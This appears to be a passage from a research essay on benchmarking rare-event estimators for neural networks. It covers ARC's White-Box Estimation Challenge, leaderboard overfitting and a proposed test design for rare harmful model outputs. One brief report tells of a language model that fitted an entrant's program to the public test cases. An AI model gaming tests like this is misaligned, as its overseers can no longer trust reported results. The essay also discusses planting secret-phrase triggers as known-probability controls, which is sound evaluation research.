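One run of a network takes about 2n²L operations, so the budget allows roughly 65,000 runs in every round. With plain sampling, doubling the number of runs halves the squared error but doubles the operations used, so the score is the same anywhere between 6,500 and 65,000 runs. Entrants could improve on that score only by getting more accuracy from each operation.

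The reference averages come from a billion runs per network, according to the *ground truth* page of AIcrowd's contest documentation. That leaves a squared error of around 10⁻¹⁰ in the references. Strong Phase 2 entries had errors of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so noise in the references hardly affected their scores.

### The companion paper

Three of the organizers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and Wilson Wu, wrote the contest's companion paper with three colleagues, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). (Wilson Wu is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) The paper's method calculates the averages from the weights, without running the network on any input.

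Their method, cumulant propagation, works through the network one layer at a time. The inputs are normal, so every weighted sum in the first layer is exactly normal, with mean 0 and a variance of about 2. After ReLU, each sum has a mean of √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so they are not normal, and the sums in the second layer are only approximately normal. The method therefore tracks cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The user chooses the highest order, K.

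This works best in wide networks, where each sum has many terms and is closer to normal. It is harder in deep networks because errors pass from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ.

They proved that, for any fixed depth, their best version reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than crude Monte Carlo once the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly use ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 for 4. With 8 hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

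The rare-event test replaces the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when the weighted sum z exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The function's average is therefore a failure probability with the limit-state function g = 3 − z. Wu and colleagues used 205 random seeds, 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons and about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. At a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, crude Monte Carlo with 5,695 runs has a relative error of 1,000%, while their estimator's was under 30%. Their estimator was more accurate than crude Monte Carlo and three other baselines until the probability fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

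They measured the root-mean-square error relative to the size of the true probabilities. On this measure, an estimate of zero has an error of 100%, which is less than the error from overestimating a probability by more than a factor of two. The Itakura–Saito loss in Wu and Hilton's testbed, by contrast, penalizes underestimates more. A method with an error under 30% can't be making much of either mistake, but when two methods both score close to 100%, the better-scoring one may be returning estimates near zero.

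This is good evidence that cumulant propagation can estimate rare events in wide, shallow, random networks, but not that it can do so in trained ones. In ARC's post about the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers say that training can make particular departures from a normal distribution much more important, and that the method would have to be adapted to track them. They compare random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expect the next step to be much harder.

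### A final ranking on new networks

Entrants could practise on 1,100 public networks in each phase, and anyone could generate more. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper describes a public set of 500,000 networks with estimated averages. Entrants could therefore test whether an idea worked on new networks without relying on the leaderboard.

The grader ran every Phase 1 submission on the same 100 networks. Fifty public networks determined the public score, and the organizers used the other fifty, which were private, to watch for overfitting. marius_binner (2026), in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed out a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The program appears to have recognized the public networks, although the organizers did not say so.

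The organizers replied that public scores would not decide any prizes. Each team could pick up to two submissions, which the organizers would run on new networks from seeds not used in either phase. They would also draw enough networks to separate close competitors. Stored answers for the 50 public networks would not help a program in this final run.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the organizers were due to announce the winners on 15 November. They also planned a report with the final leaderboard, baseline comparisons and a classification of the methods. As of early December, the final rankings and the report are hard to find, so it is unclear how much the order changed on the new networks. The scores below come from the public leaderboard and from entrants' own measurements.

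### Fifty networks and 1,405 submissions

Suppose a contest scores each submission by its average error on m random networks, where every error lies between 0 and 1. If someone fixes k submissions before seeing any scores, then with 95% confidence all k averages are within

√(ln(2k/0.05)/(2m))

of their true values, meaning the averages over all possible networks. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray, applied to all k submissions at once.

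With 50 networks and one submission, the limit is √(ln 40/100), or 0.19. For 1,405 submissions it is √(ln 56,200/100), or 0.33. That is the number of graded Phase 1 submissions that one entrant reported scanning, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a forum post that summarizes the published methods. The limit grows slowly because k is inside a logarithm. (The contest's squared errors are not on a scale from 0 to 1, so these figures are only an illustration.)

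The calculation fails if entrants use earlier scores to design later submissions. For example, a method might have eleven settings, each of which has an error of 0 or 1 on any network, with equal probability and independently of the others. Every setting then has a true average error of 0.5. An entrant could start with the first setting on all 50 networks, try the ten alternatives on the first network only, keep whichever of the eleven gives the best public score, and then repeat this for each remaining network. The program can use a different setting on each network because it can identify a network by its weights.

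After 501 submissions, the public error is almost certainly close to zero, since the chance that all eleven settings fail on a given network is only 1 in 2,048. On new networks, the program has no stored choices, so its error is still 0.5. The gap between the two errors is well above 0.31, the limit that the formula gives for 501 submissions.

The formula fails because the entrant used the scores to select the final program from 11⁵⁰ possible combinations of settings, rather than from 501 programs fixed in advance. If k is 11⁵⁰, the limit is 1.1, which is useless because errors lie between 0 and 1.

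A daily cap on submissions slows this process. The 501 submissions would take just over ten days under the Phase 1 limit and just over fifty under the Phase 2 limit.

In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a more direct remedy, the Ladder. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. In the example, changing the setting on one network can improve the average by at most 1/50, or 0.02. With a margin of 0.05, the entrant would learn nothing from such a change. They could still change the settings on many networks at once and look for larger improvements, but they would learn less from each submission.

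Entrants in real contests seem to exploit their scores much less aggressively. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, many of those competitions had test sets far larger than 50, which left less room for overfitting.

ARC and AIcrowd's final run avoids the problem without hiding any public scores, because teams choose their entries before they see any results on the new networks. The simple formula therefore applies again. If 150 teams each chose two entries, the limit would be 0.31 with 50 new networks and 0.07 with 1,000. The organizers can draw more networks, but each one requires another billion reference runs.

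### Were the public networks too easy?

Even without any adaptation, a set of 50 networks can be unusually easy or hard. According to the census, keenanpepper found this for Phase 1 by repeatedly drawing networks at random from the larger public collection and comparing their average error with that of the leaderboard's 50. Only 0.19% of 20,000 draws had an average as low, so an ordinary random sample would produce a result like this about once in 500 times.

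The difference was large enough to confuse entrants. In a later post, *"Unusually easy leaderboard set" effect is gone*, an entrant recalled tuning a method whose error was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on local networks but 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ on the leaderboard. The same post reports that, for one analytic method, the hardest tenth of networks contributed 40% of the total error. A random set of 50 networks has a 0.5% chance of containing none of these, but if it did, the average error would be a third lower.

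Nobody outside the organizing team knows whether the easy set was due to chance or a filter. The follow-up post suggests that the organizers might have left out networks whose reference averages were hard to confirm, which would remove mostly difficult ones. The organizers had said that the final run would use the same distribution as the phase's own test set. If the final run included more hard networks than the leaderboard, every entry would probably get a worse score, and entries that did well on hard networks would move up.

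The effect disappeared in Phase 2. Of random sets of 50 networks from the public collection, 14.8% had an average error at or below the leaderboard's, so the leaderboard's average was unremarkable. The worst network was only 1.9 times as hard as the median one, and 95% of the random sets had averages within about 5% of the centre. The post attributes the change to depth: Phase 1's networks had 32 layers, twice as many as Phase 2's, which gave the variation between networks more layers in which to build up. Doubling the number of test networks would therefore have helped more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2.

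### Adjustments for individual networks

Entrants also found that many apparent improvements did not carry over to new networks. According to the census, the clearest statement of this came from the entrant hyojun_kwon, who tried to choose several settings separately for each network, including the number of samples and the weight given to sampling relative to an analytic estimate. The settings looked better on the networks used to choose them, but on held-out networks the gains vanished or turned into losses.

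jamesrahenry (2026), in an updated *Technique Census of Phase 1*, collects similar results from later write-ups. One entrant's program skipped neurons with little influence, and more aggressive skipping saved computation and improved scores during development. On 24 new networks, the same thresholds made the score worse. Another team ran each network on a fixed collection of carefully spaced inputs. With knowledge of the true answers, it could pick a small subset for each network that gave an error of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, less than a third of its submitted entry's error on the public networks. But every rule it tried for picking the subset without the answers failed to transfer.

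Much of this repeats the best-of-twenty-settings problem. Corrections did better when entrants fitted them to many networks at once and then froze them. One team fitted a correction on 160 networks, checked it on 16 and evaluated it on 30 new ones. A correction of this kind reduced the error of the team's submitted entry by 17.6%.

Testing on a few more development networks can change which setting an entrant chooses. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a Phase 2 setting that looked best on two networks but not on eight.

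These accounts come from the participants themselves, and those who publish write-ups are a selected group. The entrant who scanned 1,405 submissions found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. The reported failures are still believable because the entrants had no reason to invent them and measured them on held-out networks. They found most of the failures during the contest, before the private run.

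An entrant's AI system can also overfit. In the updated census, one team reports that a language model fitted its program to the public test cases and that a second model found the problem in an audit.

### Exploiting the count of operations

A private seed does not help when an entry exploits an error in how the grader measures computation, because the entry gains just as much on new networks. ARC warned from the start that entrants could hack the counting software, for example by changing the stored count, and made them responsible for avoiding this.

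According to the updated census, one Phase 1 entrant found a less obvious error in a function that, for certain large calculations, counted multiplications but not the matching additions against the budget. This roughly doubled the number of samples that fit within the budget. The entrant had reached eleventh place on the public board with it, then disclosed the error and did not select that submission for the final run.

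The two best public scores of Phase 1, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, also disappeared after the organizers rescored the entries, leaving 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ as the best score. jamesrahenry notes that no published technique could explain the removed scores, and gives no official reason for their removal. Anyone who trusted the public leaderboard a few days earlier would have concluded that some method was more than ten times better than the eventual leader.

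In Phase 1, entrants could run code outside the counting software, but each second of running time counted against them. For Phase 2, the organizers banned all substantial calculation outside that software.

Legitimate savings in computation also affect the ranking. Over several versions, 504aldo's error stayed at about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ while the score fell by about half, from 1.06 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Most of the later gain came from faster matrix multiplication, which would help many other methods just as much. Because the score applies to the complete program, a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better idea for estimating the averages.

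### Why the organizers changed the shape

Methods based on sampling did best in Phase 1, though the leading published entries did not use plain random inputs. Several ran the network on about 66,000 directions spaced evenly over the sphere, using shortcuts to keep the computation within the budget. One of these, which also used an analytic correction, scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling.

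For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep. They said they did this to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and they expected 16 layers to be deep enough to remain a challenge. ARC had announced before the warm-up that the networks' shape would probably change in later rounds.

Under the bound conjectured by Wu and colleagues, the new shape strongly favours their family of methods. The ratio L/n fell from 32/256, or 1/8, in Phase 1 to 16/1,024, or 1/64, in Phase 2. With third-order cumulants, the bound on the error therefore falls by a factor of 8³, or 512. Sampling gets no such benefit, because the budget still allows about 65,000 runs. The ratio was also 1/64 in the companion paper's experiments with 4 layers of 256 neurons, where cumulant propagation clearly beat sampling.

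The scores reversed, much as this would suggest. In Phase 1, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reported that plain sampling with 5,000 inputs scored 4.4 times better than an analytic estimator. In Phase 2, 504aldo's cumulant method was about tenth on the public board in September, with a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling would have scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 200 times worse. Even if the Phase 1 refinements had again made sampling seven times better, its score would still have been about 30 times worse than the cumulant method's.

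The paper's algorithm would have used 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget, so 504aldo also had to find a much more efficient version. The change of shape made the family competitive, but entrants still had to do considerable work to benefit from it.

jamesrahenry measured where the advantage switches from one family to the other, using seven depths and five widths. A simple analytic method stopped beating plain sampling somewhere below 24 layers when the network had 64 neurons per layer, but only at 48 layers or more when it had 1,024. At the Phase 1 shape, the two were about equal on a typical network, with an error ratio of 1.04 and a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38.

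That comparison gave sampling only as much computation as the analytic method used, about 512 runs for a network with 256 neurons per layer. The contest gave no credit for using less than a tenth of the budget, so an entrant could take 6,500 runs with no greater scoring penalty. The scoring rule therefore favoured sampling more than a comparison at equal computation would. The choice of budget, like the choice of network, can determine which method wins.

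Changing the network's shape also changes which improvements are worth making. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), the largest remaining error with 8 layers came from pairs of neurons that were not jointly normal. With 32 layers, correcting for this reduced the error by only 1.5%, and the main problem was error that built up from one layer to the next.

### How to read the Phase 2 ranking

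The Phase 2 ranking is good evidence about which programs estimate averages well for random networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. But the organizers chose that shape after seeing sampling win on a different one, so the ranking does little to show that analytic methods are better than sampling in general. Someone who saw only the Phase 2 results could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a deep, narrow network.

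The organizers are not neutral in Boulesteix and Eugster's sense either. They helped develop cumulant propagation, and ARC said before the contest that it strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling. ARC also wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, though it would consider clever ones. That prize is separate from those for the best scores.

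But ARC wanted to improve a family of methods that it hopes to extend to trained networks, and a contest in which sampling always wins would not have helped much with that. The organizers publicly explained the change, and both phases remain on record, so the change was not selective reporting.

Counting how many top entries use cumulants would exaggerate the evidence for them, because copies of one program would count as separate results. 504aldo published the program's code before the phase closed, and another participant soon counted 13 exact copies under other accounts.

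New networks drawn from a private seed also have the same shape as the old ones, so testing on them cannot reveal that a method works only at that shape. In Phase 1, an entrant called pscamillo found that multiplying an analytic method's estimates by 0.9921 cut the squared error to about a third. The factor passed cross-validation on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, so it would probably work on new networks of that shape too. But nobody has derived it from theory, and there is no reason to expect it to be right for 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. To test that, the organizers would have to change the shape as well as the weights.

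## What the cases share, and a test design for rare model outputs

The table compares the main cases. Its last column lists which of the three faults each case does not rule out: an unrepresentative suite, benchmark overfitting or selective reporting.

| Case | Who chose the problems | Hidden from developers? | Drawn at random? | Reference | Budgets matched? | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
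| Papers that introduce a method | Its authors | No | No | Formula or long sampling run | Varies | All three |
| Breitung's counterexamples | A critic of subset simulation | No | No | Formula | Not a contest | Unrepresentative suite, overfitting by later developers |
| Moustapha and colleagues' benchmark | A group that develops surrogates | No | No | Long sampling run | Runs counted | Unrepresentative suite, some overfitting |
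| TNO challenge | Organizers | Until it closed | No | Organizers' values, some doubtful | Same cap on runs | Unrepresentative suite, selective reporting |
| BBOB suite (optimization) | Its designers | No | Within 24 functions | Built in | Runs counted | Unrepresentative suite, overfitting to the 24 functions |
| Wu and Hilton's testbed | The researchers | Half the distributions | Tokens only | 4.3 billion runs | Roughly | Unrepresentative suite |
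| White-Box Estimation Challenge | Organizers | Final networks | Weights only | A billion runs per network | Operations capped | Unrepresentative suite |

Every row includes an unrepresentative suite because a person chose the kind of problem in each case, and keeping the problems secret or drawing them at random does not affect that choice.

In these cases, test problems are drawn at random only where the correct answer is easy to obtain. BBOB's problems are constructed with known answers, and the two neural-network tests use systems small enough to run billions of times. The tests best protected against overfitting therefore use the systems least like the ones people worry about.

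Budgets that look equal often count only one kind of computation. Wu and Hilton gave each method roughly 65,536 model calls, but MHIS used 98,304 for every token and ITGIS also needed gradients. QLD shared one set of 65,536 calls across all 256 tokens in a setting, or 256 calls per token. The budget also excluded tuning. The researchers tried nine temperatures on 100 tokens for each combination of importance sampler, model and distribution. If those trials ran at full length, tuning took 3.5 times as much computation as the 256 test estimates.

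### How studies of full answers check their estimates

A wider test would have to include whole answers. Several recent studies have estimated how often models give answers of a certain kind, and they check their estimates in quite different ways.

Each prompt has some probability of producing an unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set. They fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the small set, on a transformed scale, and extend the line to make the forecast.

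To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They made each forecast using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared it with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of that maximum 72% of the time.

The researchers could compute each true value with a single pass through the model because they measured the probability of one fixed sentence. Real harmful answers can take many forms. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key term, they had to estimate the probability by sampling. They usually sampled 100 answers per prompt, which is too few to measure probabilities much below 1%. Both sets of prompts came from the same generator, so the check doesn't cover users who ask in new ways.

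Angell and colleagues compared their importance sampling estimates with 10,000 direct answers per request, and excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 was harmful. For one model, Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of the 313 requests produced a harmful answer, so the exclusion removes about 257 requests, the ones with the rarest failures. Some of the published estimates, including one of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², are far too small to check with 10,000 answers.

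They also had a model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and found that wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the original wording and 14% for the worst rewording. They then split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and found good agreement. But with 25 versions of each request, almost every request had versions on both sides of the split. The test therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether it works for new requests.

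In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep the version that is harder to read. It then corrects for this bias. They compared the method with direct sampling that generated the same number of tokens, about 400 million.

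Direct sampling can check the method only where it produces enough hard-to-read stories. For rarer stories, Dorman and colleagues estimated their error by resampling whole runs and by recomputing the results from half of each run. Some estimates for the rarest stories changed by nearly 100%, and they conclude that these are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Neither check would reveal a kind of unreadable text that every run had missed.

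Liu and colleagues compared their own method with that of Angell and colleagues and with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer text towards the rare event as the model writes it. They used one story prompt and allowed each method 14,336 samples per run. The rare event was a toxic story, with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Over 40 runs, the average estimate from one version of their method was within 1.0% of the reference, compared with 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

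These percentages mean little, because the reference comes from about 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576 and is itself uncertain by about 28%. The averages over 40 runs are uncertain by at least a quarter as well. The spread of single estimates is more informative:

| Method | Standard deviation of one estimate | Share of runs that returned zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, best version by spread | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |
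| Crude Monte Carlo (calculated) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |

Angell and colleagues needed far fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo in their own paper. When Liu and colleagues tested the method for a competing paper, its estimates varied more than crude Monte Carlo's would have with the same number of samples, although it returned zero much less often. The model and task were different, and Liu and colleagues may have been less skilled with a method they didn't invent. Still, the difference between the two results resembles the gap that Buchka and colleagues measured in bioinformatics.

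Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests, with 1,024 answers per run. In two of the three categories in their main results for Llama-3.1-8B, the reference probabilities were 2.6% and 3.8%. Crude Monte Carlo with 1,024 answers would have had standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points. These typical errors are smaller than those of any method in their table, which doesn't include crude Monte Carlo.

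### A test in seven steps

In the design below, a family is one combination of a model, an input distribution and a kind of behaviour. An instance is a single problem within a family, such as one target token or one request.

1. State what the estimates are for, and list families that cover that use. Rashki and Faes want authors to name the problems a method is designed for, and listing families is an inference from their advice. A list could combine Angell and colleagues' reworded requests, the toxic and unreadable stories, and a test by Jones and colleagues in which a model answers two-option questions about seeking power, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The probability of the bad option can be read directly from the model's output, so the reference is exact.

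2. Draw the instances at random within each family, as Wu and Hilton did with target tokens. The same procedure could choose requests, wordings and the threshold for what counts as a failure. The threshold can matter a good deal. When Liu and colleagues lowered it and reused their samples, the two competing methods gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, while versions of their own method were wrong by 1% to 14%.

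3. Plant some behaviours with a known probability, including some that no search over inputs could find. This step is an inference from Wu and Hilton's hash-function example, which they discussed but did not build into their testbed.

4. Give developers one set of families to work on and another for choosing settings, and draw the final set after every team has fixed its method. Wu and Hilton held back four distributions, and the White-Box organizers planned to draw new networks once teams had chosen their entries. Two further rules are inferences. All versions of a request should go into the same set, and the random seed should come from an event after the deadline, such as a public lottery draw, so that even the organizers can't know the final problems in advance. Organizers should also limit how many scores developers see, since the simple error bound fails once they adapt to those scores.

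5. Allow every method the same total computation per family. Dorman and colleagues matched the number of generated tokens, which is fairer than matching the number of stories, because their method rewrites only part of each one. Counting tuning in the total is an inference from Wu and Hilton's temperature search. So is entering crude Monte Carlo at the same budget, which Liu and colleagues' results show is worth doing. Organizers should use at least two budgets, because Wu and Hilton found that QLD stopped improving as they gave it more samples.

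6. Name several losses in advance, and say which one decides the winner. Parulekar and Liu match the penalty for low estimates to the intended use. The organizers should also decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a tie. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that fixes such limits in advance.

7. Report every family and every failed run. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons a researcher makes, not just those they might want to report. Dorman and colleagues discarded runs that had not settled down, but marked them on their graphs. Requests with no observed failures should also stay in the results, which is an inference from Angell and colleagues' exclusions. Zero failures in 10,000 answers gives a 95% upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which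 is enough to expose an estimate of 1%.

### Planting a behaviour with a known probability

Suppose eight positions in a prompt each contain one of ten equally likely words, chosen independently. The designer picks a secret eight-word phrase and makes the model output a special marker token only when all eight words match, so the failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁸. The GKLS generator works in a similar way.

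The designer can also control how hard the phrase is to find. In a graded version, the limit-state function is g = 7.5 − c, where c is the number of matching words, so each correct word brings the model closer to failure. A flat version fails on the same inputs, but its g is −0.5 when all eight words match and 7.5 otherwise.

A search that changes one word at a time should solve the graded version easily. In the flat version, g stays the same until the whole phrase is right, and a sample of 65,536 random prompts would include the phrase only about once in 1,500 attempts. A method that examines the weights might still find the part of the network that recognizes the phrase. A designer who wants a behaviour that neither approach can find could use the hash function.

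The probability is exact only if the designer writes the phrase detector directly into the network. Training the model to respond to the phrase would be more natural, but the model might also learn to respond to similar phrases. If it responded to a tenth of the 72 phrases with exactly one wrong word, the failure probability would be 8.2 times the intended value. Sampling could not rule out such extra responses at a level of 10⁻⁸, so behaviours planted by training should be common enough to measure directly, perhaps around 10⁻⁵.

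Planted behaviours would serve as positive controls, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* defines as cases in which the researcher knows there is something to find. The same paper uses a null test that compares two samples from one model. Entering identical copies of one method would be the equivalent null test here.

### How many families a test needs

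Wu and Hilton's results for the 4-layer model are a realistic example. The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss of the two importance samplers on each distribution, after the correction that removes zeros. A lower loss is better, so a positive difference favours MHIS.

| Input distribution | ITGIS | MHIS | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hexadecimal characters | 2.31 | 2.08 | 0.23 |
| Capitalized Python words | 2.09 | 2.30 | −0.20 |
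| Python ending in a colon | 2.13 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| Python starting with "if" | 1.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Capital letters and punctuation | 2.05 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| English words | 0.99 | 1.31 | −0.31 |
| Spanish words | 1.66 | 2.19 | −0.53 |
| Repeated word pattern | 2.30 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| Average | 1.92 | 1.48 | 0.44 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.78, so their average has a standard error of 0.78/√8 = 0.28. The average advantage of MHIS is only 1.6 standard errors, which gives p = 0.15. It is also 1.6 standard errors when measured by squared log error. If the eight distributions are a random sample of those that matter, these results don't establish that MHIS is better on this model.

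To detect an average difference d with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

F = 7.85(s/d)² + 2

families, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between families. With d = 0.44 and s = 0.78, that is 27 families. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 100. A test with eight families would detect the 0.44 difference a little less than 30% of the time.

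Comparing more methods further raises the number of families needed. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (Campelo and Wanner, 2019) accounts for this with Holm's procedure, which sets a stricter standard for the most significant result when there are several comparisons. Four methods make six pairs, and the strictest comparison would need 41 families instead of 27.

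Adding more tokens to each family does much less. If each of F families has m tokens, the variance of the average difference is

(B + W/m)/F,

where B is the variance between families and W is the variance between tokens in the same family. More tokens shrink only the second term. Suppose the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 3 from token to token, so W = 9. With 256 tokens, W/m is 0.035, while B is about 0.58. Quadrupling the number of tokens would reduce the required number of families from 27 to 26.

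Under the same assumption, 48 families with 16 tokens each (768 problems) would give as much power as 27 families with 256 tokens each (6,912 problems). *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) similarly treats the number of problems, not the number of runs on each, as the effective sample size.

Treating all 1,927 tokens from the eight distributions as independent would be a serious mistake, because the standard error would fall to about 0.07 and MHIS would seem to win by more than six standard errors. Three models tested on the same eight distributions are not 24 independent families either, because a distribution that is hard for one model may be hard for the others.

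Running both methods on the same problems often makes a comparison more sensitive, because differences in difficulty cancel out. It makes almost no difference in this example because the two methods' losses are practically uncorrelated across distributions. Different distributions seem to be hard for each method.

### Cost, artificial failures and human choice

The most obvious objection is that the reference values take too much computation. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes about 10⁸ answers, or 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens at 500 tokens per answer. Jones and colleagues limited their tests to deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation set because checking anything larger would have taken too much computation.

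A large company may be able to do this much sampling. Dorman and colleagues cite a report that Google's Gemini models process about 10¹⁵ tokens a month. At that rate, references for 27 families with one behaviour each would take about an hour. A university group would probably have to rely on small models, planted behaviours and events with exact probabilities, such as the two-option questions, and use direct sampling only for more common failures.

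Researchers usually have another model judge whether an answer is harmful, and more sampling doesn't correct that judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a behaviour with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ will appear to have a probability of about 10⁻⁴, and nearly all the flagged answers will be harmless. The test could still rank methods by how well they predict the judge's decisions, but a method might win by finding the judge's errors. People should therefore check a random sample of the flagged answers in each family.

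Another objection to planted behaviours is that natural failures may look nothing like a secret phrase. When Dorman and colleagues examined the least readable stories, many contained one syllable repeated dozens of times. A model can start repeating itself like this in many ways, and the failure builds up gradually. A method that does well on this kind of failure could do badly on planted phrases, and vice versa. The organizers should therefore report planted behaviours separately and leave them out of the overall average. Planted behaviours help show what a method can't find, but any ranking that included them would depend on how many the designer planted.

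Even with a random seed, people would still choose the families. Organizers could reduce the influence of that choice by sampling inputs from real usage records and by having supporters of rival methods each propose some of the families. This would not cover failures that nobody has thought of or uses that don't exist yet.

Reporting results for each family would at least let users apply their own weights. In the example above, ITGIS beats MHIS by an average of 0.42 on English and Spanish words but loses by an average of 0.73 on the other six distributions. MHIS's overall lead of 0.44 would mislead someone who works only with English and Spanish words.
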